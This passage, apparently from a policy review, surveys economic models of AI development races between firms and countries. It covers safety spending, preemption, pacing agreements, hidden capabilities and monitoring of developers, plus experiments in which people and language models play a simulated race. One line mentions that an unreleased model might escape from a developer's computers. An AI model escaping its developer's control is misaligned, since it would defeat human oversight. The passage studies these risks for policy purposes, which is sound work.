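| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Teams that know only their own capability take large risks when they are weak. The most capable team still wins, so the winner takes large risks only if every team is weak, which is unlikely when μ is high. Adding teams makes that even less likely, which is why five teams are safer than two in one comparison in the table.

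If teams know one another's capability, the leader's choice of safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Two strong teams are often close in capability, so knowing about each other can make a race between them much more dangerous. When enmity and μ are both low, it may instead be safer for teams to know one another's capability.

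These results assume that the team with the higher score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect who wins. They call a race decisive if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. In their numerical example, knowledge of rivals makes the race more dangerous only if a lead of 0.1, a tenth of what a team gains by abandoning all precautions, gives more than about a 65% chance of winning. In less decisive races, this knowledge makes the race safer, because teams that see they are far apart compete less and close rivals have less to gain from cutting corners.

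Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's carelessness can cause one too, teams take fewer precautions, because each receives only part of the benefit of its own care. This version is closer to the two-developer example, in which both developers' shortcuts add to the danger.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the missile race of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Better information might have slowed this race, but illustrative cases like this one do not test the model.

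In both models, teams choose their level of safety only once, so no team can respond to another's restraint. Models that let firms choose when to move, such as the one in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), drop this assumption.

### Dividing an industry among more firms

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each extra team adds its own capability to the race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead hold total resources fixed and vary the number of firms that share them. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. They find that splitting the industry among more firms shifts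 resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

A hypothetical example much simpler than their model shows why. Suppose a firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total spending on speed, and the chance of disaster is the fraction of its own resources that the winner spent on speed. A firm earns nothing unless it wins without a disaster. A single firm would spend almost nothing on speed, because it would win anyway, so the chance of disaster would be almost zero. Two equal firms would each spend a third of their resources on speed, making the chance of disaster 33%. It would rise to 40% with three equal firms and 44% with five, even if the industry's total resources were the same in every case.

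Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner, a disaster costs every firm 150, and half of all attempts end in disaster. The winner's expected payoff is −25. But a firm that stays out while its rival goes ahead can expect −75. Joining the race with an even chance of winning improves this to −50, though both firms would prefer that neither raced.

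This may explain why some executives warn about AI while building it and ask for rules that would bind the whole industry. But a company might also favour such rules because it expects smaller rivals to find compliance harder.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, each may spend some of the extra resources on safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When the industry is above the critical size, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. Limits on computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry less safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments to go slowly and a cautious public project can all help in some circumstances.

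The shift towards speed depends on assuming that firms compete for a fixed pool of resources and that whatever they use for speed is lost to safety. The shift would be smaller if some safety work also improved products. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for instance, may both prevent accidents and attract customers. New firms may also add to the pool by bringing their own money and chips, as they do in a later model by the economist Li Gan.

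### Three reasons to hurry

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan tries to measure how much each reason for racing contributes. In the model, three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. The race covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

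A catastrophe at any of the three developers wipes out all of them. If there is no catastrophe, the developers share half of the industry's value equally, and one of them wins the other half. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning but does not guarantee it. A one-year lead over a rival multiplies a developer's odds against that rival by 2.5.

Slowing the takeoff usually makes it safer because safety research has more time to produce results. Gan measures the danger by adding up the hazard rate over the whole period. Cutting this cumulative hazard by 0.01 raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 1%.

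A developer that delays by a month loses 0.25% of its expected payoff because the reward comes later and another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize fall, for a total loss of 2.75%. Its delay reduces only the hazard from its own research, which is a third of the industry's hazard. So it will delay only if a month's delay by all three developers would cut the industry's cumulative hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule that slowed everyone equally, nobody's odds of winning would change, and a month's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the hazard by just 0.25%.

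In general, the reduction that a racing developer requires is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a lead affects the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan splits it into three parts:

| Reason to hurry | Formula | Size per month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25% |
| Hazard externality | (N − 1)r | 0.50% |
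| Contest | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5% |

Gan then removes the contest and the hazard externality from the model in turn. To remove the contest, Gan awards the prize by lottery, so speed no longer affects who wins. To remove the externality, Gan has each developer count all of the hazard from its own research instead of a third of it.

| Conditions | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
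|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the externality closes only 39%. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A developer that counts only a third of its hazard needs three times as large a safety benefit to make up for any reduction in its odds of winning. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

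These numbers describe a scenario, and nobody has measured the part due to the contest in a real market. Gan assumed that racing developers use half of their computing power for capability, then chose the contest strength that would make them do so. The 7.5% is therefore what remains after accounting for discounting and the externality. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI.

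The claim that rivalry for the prize is the main cause of racing is convincing only to someone who already thinks the danger is high. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest part shrinks to about 1% a month and accounts for an average of only 44% of the gap. Below about 12%, discounting and the externality alone are enough to make developers devote half of their computing power to capability. Gan notes that AI researchers' median estimates in surveys are 5–10%, although those surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff.

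The common rule is also not the safest policy for the public, because Gan chose it to maximise the developers' own payoffs. Counting the harm to everyone else would generally justify more delay.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each developer devotes more of its computing power to capability when there are more developers. With two developers, each devotes 11% and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four, each devotes 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance is 81%. These figures depend on the assumption that the industry's total hazard at a given speed does not change with the number of developers. If each new developer adds its own hazard, the others may slow down, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated.

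The two models differ more on whether one company's restraint slows its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals slow down when a firm credibly commits to safety. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. With the model's main numbers, rivals barely react to a small slowdown, and if the prize were smaller they would speed up. But when one developer adopts the common-rule pace of 0.06%, the other two cut their share from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then drops to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what a rule for all three would bring.

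If all developers published every capability finding immediately, they would slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without an agreement, because nobody could get ahead and each developer's research would speed up everyone equally. But companies usually publish late and keep some findings private, which restores some of the competition. The model also leaves out the help that publication would give foreign competitors.

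### The White House Accord in the model

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits in September 2026. The Accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI, so each developer in the model gains as much from speed as before. Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race. Turning its commitments into law would make them binding, but each company could still choose its speed.

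Audits could reduce the danger by making developers work harder on safety. If every developer raised its spending on safety from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But racing developers would also raise their spending on capability from 50% to 75%, using computing power that would otherwise serve customers. Under a common rule, the same spending on safety would reduce the chance to 4%. If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the chance would fall to 63% at developers' old speed, or to 66% in a faster race.

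The conclusion about speed follows almost directly from how Gan set up the model. Developers choose only their speed, and nothing in the Accord changes what they gain from speed. An audit that delayed the release of a dangerous AI system would slow a developer down, but Gan's model includes no such audits and doesn't represent how well auditors do their work. Gan's calculations are more informative about how much of the benefit of better safety work might be lost to faster development. Outside the model, several developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures before the Accord, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little evidence about how well these measures work in the long term.

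### When customers punish unsafe products

None of these race models includes customers who avoid a careless developer. In the two-developer example, suppose customers can see who skipped the tests, and their distrust lowers that developer's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, to the careful rival's benefit. A developer that skips the tests still gains 20 points from speed but now loses 5 points overall, so both developers keep the tests even though competition is as strong as before.

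A similar incentive explains Tsoy's finding that competition pushes firms that build products on a language model towards more safety. For example, a travel agency's chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation or lead to a fine. A safer chatbot reduces these risks and helps the agency take business from competitors. But adding more competitors does not always increase safety, because each firm then earns less and has less reason to invest in its own safety work.

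The supplier has a weaker incentive because it benefits from safety only through its fees, which it negotiates separately with each firm. Tsoy analyses only errors smaller than catastrophes, so the result does not contradict the models of AI races.

Competition has affected safety differently across industries. Early airlines sometimes cut corners on safety because they had high fixed costs and thin profits, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Drug companies gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not routinely race to the bottom on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that this is most plausibly because regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of their failures.

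Customers are much less able to discipline a company when its accidents mainly hurt other people. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market pressure gives companies a reason beyond legal liability to prevent ordinary product accidents, but does too little to prevent catastrophes that hurt people who never bought the product. Liability could fill the gap if companies could pay for the harm. In the two-developer example, a developer that had to cover society's full loss of 1,000 would face an expected cost of 30 from skipping the tests, which is more than the 20 it would gain. But if it could pay no more than 500 before going bankrupt, its expected cost would be only 15, and it would skip the tests.

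Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, proposes requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, preferably through a specialised insurer they own together. If a developer had to insure the full 1,000, skipping the tests would add 30 to the fair price of its insurance. The insurer would have to notice that the developer had skipped the tests and estimate how much this raised the chance of a disaster that had never happened.

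## Models of when rivals race, deploy early or hold back

In most of the race models so far, each developer chooses its speed or its level of safety only once. In practice, a developer may also consider whether a rival is about to deploy first, or whether the rival would slow down if the developer did. Three recent models cover these questions. In one, rivals deploy just as early when the possible disaster is larger, but in the other two, a larger possible disaster can lead them to hold back.

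### A disaster that winner and loser share

A company that cannot reverse an investment often does better to delay it, even if it would be profitable today. Suppose a project costs 100 and is worth 110 now, but in a year it will be worth either 160 or 60, both equally likely. Investing now earns 10. A company that waits can skip the project if its value falls, so it earns 60 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 30. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) calculated that under reasonable assumptions it is best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its costs.

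A rival can make the option to wait worthless. If a competitor will take the project next week, the company should invest now and earn its 10. Economists call this preemption, which means acting early to stop a rival from acting first.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies the idea to AGI. Two rivals can each deploy it at a cost of I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the rival that deployed it (the leader) gets a share 1 − S and the other (the follower) gets S. If it is unsafe, both lose D. Their expected payoffs are

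leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it disappears when a rival compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

and D has no effect on this threshold.

For example, suppose deployment costs 10, the AGI is 80% likely to be safe, the winner takes everything, and a disaster would cost each rival 100. Leading is better than following if the AGI is worth more than 12.5, but the leader expects a profit only above 37.5. If the AGI is worth 25, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 20, so each rival would rather lead. If a disaster would cost 1,000 instead, the expected losses would be 190 and 200, and leading would still be better by 10.

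Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". When the damage from the disaster is 100, the region runs from 12.5 to 37.5. When the damage is 1,000, it runs from 12.5 to 262.5, so a worse disaster widens the range in which rivals deploy at an expected loss.

A developer that distrusts a rival's safety work has even more reason to deploy early. Suppose it believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%. Letting the rival go first would add 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, so the developer is willing to deploy once its AGI is worth 6.25. If the harm from a disaster were 200 instead of 100, it would deploy even an AGI worth nothing to keep the rival from going first. Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but limited AI accident, would slow the race unless it led to new rules.

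Tan considers two kinds of rule that would raise the example's threshold for deployment to 62.5, the point at which deployment benefits the two rivals taken together. One makes the leader alone liable for an unsafe deployment. The liability must be twice the cost of the disaster to each rival, or 200 in the example, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much collateral against a global catastrophe. The other guarantees the follower a share of the AGI's value, 40% in the example.

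The argument's main weakness is that it compares leading only with following. If neither rival deployed an AGI worth 25, neither would lose anything, which is better for both than leading. A rival that expected the other to wait would therefore wait too. Tan accepts that restraint can be stable before a race begins, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in a study for the RAND Corporation. But he argues that once a race has begun, each side must treat the other's acceleration as given. Tan builds this assumption into the model and does not derive it. He also compares payoffs at a single moment, even though he assumes that AGI becomes safer with more research. If holding back delayed even one rival's deployment, it could make a disaster less likely for both.

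### Pacing when rivals can respond

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can respond to each other at any time. A safety threshold, the highest level of capability that people know how to handle, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. When either firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

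A firm's own progress at full speed makes its profit grow at rate α, and its rival's progress at full speed makes it shrink at a lower rate, β. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace themselves to stay exactly at the safety threshold, their profits grow at g(α − β), without any danger. The paper allows the hazard rate to rise as capabilities move further above the threshold, but the results are easier to see with a constant hazard rate h. For two firms that start level at the threshold and discount future profits at rate r, the value of all future profits, as a multiple of current annual profit, is

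pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r + h − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when h is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth that both firms get from racing. Below this cutoff, the firms cannot pace permanently, because either firm can guarantee itself at least the racing value by racing, whatever its rival does, and would abandon any arrangement worth less.

Above the cutoff, a threat known as a grim trigger can sustain pacing. Each firm paces as long as the other always has, and races forever after any departure. The threat is credible as long as h is at most (1 − g)α, because racing is then the best response to a rival that always races. If h is higher, a firm in the lead would rather stay at the safety threshold for a while, even if its rival were racing to catch up. Pacing is then still an equilibrium, but always racing is not.

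Suppose a firm's own progress adds 20% a year to its profit, its rival's progress takes away 10%, firms discount the future at 30% a year, and safety advances at half of full speed. The two cutoffs are then 5% and 10% a year.

| Hazard rate above the threshold | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 4.00 | 4.35 | racing |
| 6% a year | 4.00 | 3.85 | racing or pacing |
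| 9% a year | 4.00 | 3.45 | racing or pacing |
| 12% a year | 4.00 | 3.13 | pacing |

A more dangerous technology can therefore lead to a safer outcome. If the hazard is 3% a year, the firms race and a disaster is certain to happen eventually, whereas at 12% they can pace forever without one. The higher hazard has this effect only because a disaster would end the firms' own profits, so greater harm to the public alone would not change their behaviour.

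Between the cutoffs, both firms would prefer to pace but may still race. A firm does not benefit from slowing down if its rival will race anyway, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, much as it does for the banks in Farhi and Tirole's model.

The table covers only strategies that depend on the firms' current positions, but firms could also follow plans that depend on all their past actions. The paper proves that even these plans always lead to racing if h is below the lower cutoff and r + h is greater than (α² + β²)/(α − β). In the example, with a hazard rate of 3%, the second condition holds only if firms discount the future at more than 47% a year. At a discount rate of 30%, permanent pacing is still impossible, but the proof does not rule out a mixture of racing and restraint.

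Some such mixtures are dangerous. In the paper's model, when a firm's own progress is profitable enough, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing beyond the safety threshold, and both earn more than they would by pacing. Cooperation that benefits the firms may still be risky for everyone else.

Pacing also has to start early enough. At a hazard rate of 9%, two firms that are tied and slightly above the threshold will pause until safety catches up. But if they are more than about 0.6 years of full-speed progress above it, the wait would be longer than 15 months, and they would rather race forever. Faster progress on safety would shorten the wait and lower both cutoffs.

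All of this assumes that both firms know where the safety threshold is. Real developers may disagree about which capabilities people know how to handle, so a firm that stays within its own estimate of the threshold could look to its rival as if it were racing. If the firms follow a grim trigger strategy, one such misreading would permanently end their cooperation.

### Hidden capabilities

Developers can also hide progress, because rivals usually see a new AI system only when a company releases it. A second version of the model adds a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the rival cannot see the capability, and it earns no profit and creates no danger.

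During the delay, a firm can race in secret while its rival paces. By the time the rival notices and starts racing too, the first firm has a permanent lead. In the example above, pacing can last at a hazard rate of 6% only if the delay is shorter than about 10 months. At 9% the limit is about six years, and at 10% or more pacing can last however long the delay is. In every case, it remains possible that both firms race.

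The six-year limit is long because a lead is worth little in this example. A year of secret racing gives a firm a lead of half a year, which raises its profit by only about 5%. The limits would also be less reassuring if hidden models were dangerous before their release, for example because one could escape from a developer's computers.

The paper suggests that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer, could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models. But faster detection does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that advance at full speed until they stop for good. When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other will. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop in time. If detection takes too long, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues,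 so both may race until a disaster happens.

The firms may also doubt that their rival would ever stop. In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to. If the rates in the example are yearly and news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, the firms can still stop on an agreed date, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be too dangerous. If the news takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, waiting for proof is tempting enough to ruin the agreement, so neither firm stops. If it takes less than about seven months, a firm can stop first, because a willing rival will soon notice and follow. When trust is low, a modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none.

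### A frontrunner and a laggard

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that compete to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant tasks. One country, the frontrunner, may be ahead of the other, the laggard. Each decides once whether to pause or race. Racing makes a country more likely to win, but its superintelligence then has a 15% chance of causing a disaster. If a country pauses and still wins, its superintelligence is safe.

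A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a disaster costs both countries C. A country's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(loss) × [t(1 − W) − (1 − t)C]

where s is the chance that its own superintelligence would be safe and t is the chance that its rival's would be. Both are 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

Suppose the countries are equally capable and the winner takes everything, so W is 1. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. With the paper's low setting for uncertainty, a country that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time. If a disaster costs 5 times as much as a safe win is worth, racing against a rival that pauses pays 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 5), or about 0.08, while pausing pays 0.5. The same formula gives the other payoffs:

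| Cost of disaster (C) | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, so both race. When C is 5, each does best to copy its rival, so racing together and pausing together are both stable, and which one happens depends on trust. When C is 10, each does better by pausing even if its rival races. Pausing together becomes stable at C = 1.59, and racing together stops being stable at C = 8.86.

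A gap in capability can lead one country to pause while the other races. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and C is 3. The frontrunner pauses, because it will probably win anyway and has little reason to risk a disaster. The laggard races, because this raises its own chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion".

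Pausing becomes easier when skill and speed have less effect on who wins. Doubling the paper's measure of uncertainty lowers the two switching points for equal countries, from 1.59 to 0.76 and from 8.86 to 2.16. A smaller prize also lowers both points.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because fear of losing control over AI is growing. They cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These are evidence that concern has increased, but they don't measure C, which represents how governments weigh a disaster against victory.

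The model also assumes, optimistically, that if both countries pause, one of them will still build superintelligence and it will certainly be safe. The pause is therefore closer to a period of perfectly effective safety work than to a ban. Pausing would be worth less if some danger remained afterwards.

### When the players are companies

Companies have less to lose from a disaster than countries do. When the winner takes everything, the owners of a losing company get nothing even without a disaster, and limited liability means a disaster cannot leave them with less. If they care only about money, C is zero, and a company in the example does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Owners and managers who feared for their own lives would behave as if C were higher.

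This result could change in a less one-sided market. Even when C is zero, equally capable companies can sustain a pause if W is below about 0.39, meaning that a company that loses the race without a disaster still gets more than about 61% of what the winner gets. The fear of losing this income in a disaster makes a pause stable, although racing remains stable too.

There are also more than two leading AI companies, and Roussel and colleagues expect additional players to make a pause harder to sustain. Two countries might agree to a pause that their companies could not have arranged, because a government can order every developer in its country to pause, while a company can only bind itself.

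### Why the models disagree

In all three models, a disaster hurts both sides, but the models differ on whether holding back can prevent it. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, so a country that holds back gives up the prize and faces the same danger. In the other two models, the players avoid the danger if both hold back. If a disaster hurt only the side that caused it, the rivals in Tan's model would become more cautious as the potential harm grew, because letting the other side go first would be safe.

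Players in a repeated game can punish a rival that breaks an agreement. When C is 1 in the model of Roussel and colleagues, a country gains 0.07 by racing while its rival pauses. Suppose the two countries played the same game again with each new generation of AI. If racing once led to racing in every later round, the country that broke the agreement would lose about 0.22 in each of those rounds. Pausing could then last if both countries gave the next round at least a quarter of the weight of the current one.

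*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* concludes that a voluntary pledge to develop at the pace a common rule would set would fail, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. But developers in the paper's model choose one speed for the whole period, so they cannot punish a broken pledge. The conclusion may be too pessimistic for developers that can watch and respond to one another.

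The threat of punishment deters cheating only if the cheat still has something to lose. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a small lead brings slightly higher profits, and the rival can still hurt the leader by racing. The first developer to build safe AGI wins the contest in Tan's model, so the loser cannot retaliate later. A developer that expects the next breakthrough to be decisive might therefore break a pacing agreement that had worked for years.

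Fiercer rivalry can make cooperation harder or easier, depending on the model. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a larger advantage for the winner makes racing more attractive. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a larger loss from a rival's progress, β, lowers the hazard rate at which pacing becomes possible, because when both firms race, they cancel out more of each other's gains.

Better information can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what it reveals. Cheating on an agreement is less profitable when rivals find out quickly. But Tan argues that although reliable monitoring would calm the early part of a race, when neither side is close to AGI, a laggard who learned that its rival was almost ready might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Evaluators could reduce this danger by confirming that each developer is keeping to an agreed limit, without revealing how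 close it is to a breakthrough.

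## Experiments with people and language models in simulated races

The formal race models give different results partly because they make different assumptions about how rivals respond to each other. Experiments can show how people respond when they face similar choices for real money. The subjects so far have been volunteers, students, finance professionals and language models, not the managers of AI companies.

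### People in a two-company race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han paired adult volunteers online and had each play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a company forward one step and unsafe development 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points in each round. If both players chose safe development, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose unsafe, they earned 2 each. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, which the two players split if they tied.

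Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all her earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on her group, if she had chosen unsafe development every time, and half that if she had chosen it half the time. A loser kept what she had earned in the rounds, however often she had chosen unsafe development.

A single unsafe choice could decide the race. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose safe development tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses unsafe development once, she finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of a setback, so her expected earnings rise to about 99. If both always choose unsafe development, they tie again but can expect only 6.8 each. When the maximum risk is 10%, two players who always choose unsafe development can expect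 61 each, slightly more than two who always choose safe development.

The 338 players in the main analysis responded much less to the risk than these figures would justify. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. The 10% group, which they added later, was more reckless, but 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. In a regression that accounted for nationality, age, sex and the pairing of players, the differences between risk levels were small enough to be due to chance. Domingos and Han also measured each player's general taste for risk with a choice of gambles before the race, but it did not predict how the player would act in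 the race.

The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were more than twice as high if her rival had just done so. A second analysis, which accounted for lasting differences between pairs, gave a smaller effect that fell just short of statistical significance. Part of the pattern may therefore come from pairs that settled into unsafe play together.

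The evidence for the claim in the study's title is weaker. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, those who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. When a player had chosen unsafe development in the previous round, the estimated relationship was reversed. Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against interpreting the results as causal.

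The prize was worth £2, and bonuses could not exceed £5. A player who suffered a setback lost only a little money that she had gained in the previous half hour, which may be why a 90% risk frightened people no more than a 60% risk. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how careful a company would be if its survival were at stake.

The experiment is also weak evidence about disasters that hurt everyone. A reckless player endangered only herself, whereas an engineered pathogen made with one developer's model could also harm careful developers. Sharing the danger would weaken the selfish reason for care, as in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, but it would also add a moral reason to avoid harming others. People might therefore be more or less careful than they were in the experiment.

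### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, the rate of choosing unsafe development was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average of 56%. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

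For five of the models, Pham and colleagues also give rates for whole races at each level of risk. The table compares these rates with those for people and for a simulation by Domingos and Han, in which players follow simple strategies, such as copying the rival's last move, and tend to switch to strategies that earn more.

| Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
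|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated strategies | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People (from round 2) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The simulated players switch abruptly from unsafe to safe development as the risk rises, which neither people nor these five models did. Claude Opus 5 came closest, choosing unsafe development almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. To match the human results, Domingos and Han had to make the simulated players respond far less to their earnings.

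People varied much more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to sort play in the first five rounds by similarity, and it found eleven groups. Human players appeared in all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 and 93% of those by Claude Sonnet 5 fell into just two. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, since about half of its play fitted none of the groups.

This uniformity could matter if AI companies asked language models for strategic advice. Suppose five companies each consult a different person, and each adviser independently has a 56% chance of recommending speed. All five will recommend it only about 5.5% of the time. If the companies instead ask the same model and describe the same low risk, a model like Claude Opus 5 will probably tell all of them to go fast. If they describe a high risk, it might tell them all to be careful, which would be good, but a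 shared mistake about the size of the risk would then mislead them all at once. This coincidence effect could arise even if the model gave better advice on average than people do.

Companies might still get different advice from the same model, because the wording of the question strongly affects the answer. Pham and colleagues told the models that their company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious attitude to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A bold company could therefore receive bold advice from a model that is cautious by default. Developers would also probably consult their own models, which would make the advice they receive less alike than if they all used one.

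The models may not have understood the game when they made their choices. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven models in the experiment. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and expected earnings 17% of the time. When the researchers showed it the consequences of each action, its rate of unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%. Stronger models may understand the game much better, but the study does not establish whether the seven did.

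Two of the models also played races with more companies, ten for each combination of company count and risk level. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16.2% of the time with three companies, 26.8% with four and 21.9% with five. For GPT-5.4-nano the rates were 83.7%, 87.0% and 84.0%. The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would predict that racing rises steadily with the number of companies, but neither language model showed this pattern.

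However, this is a poor test of that prediction because adding companies also changed the payoff for being careful. The companies shared a fixed sum each round, and each careful company paid 1. If all were careful, each earned 1 per round in a two-company race but lost 0.2 in a five-company race. The larger races also had longer prompts and no matching two-company games for comparison.

### Cooperation when the danger point is uncertain

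In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied a disaster that hurts everyone. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and divided them into groups of ten. Each student could give up to 20 chips to a joint project. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip given earned each group member €0.05, but if the group gave fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before deciding, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, neither of which was binding.

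Groups of students who knew that the threshold was 150 gave an average of 150.9 chips, and eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. Other groups knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. They gave an average of 77.2 chips. Nine of these ten groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 7% chance of avoiding it.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have the same harmful effect. When the threshold was 150 chips and the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, groups gave an average of 155.5 chips, and all ten groups avoided the loss.

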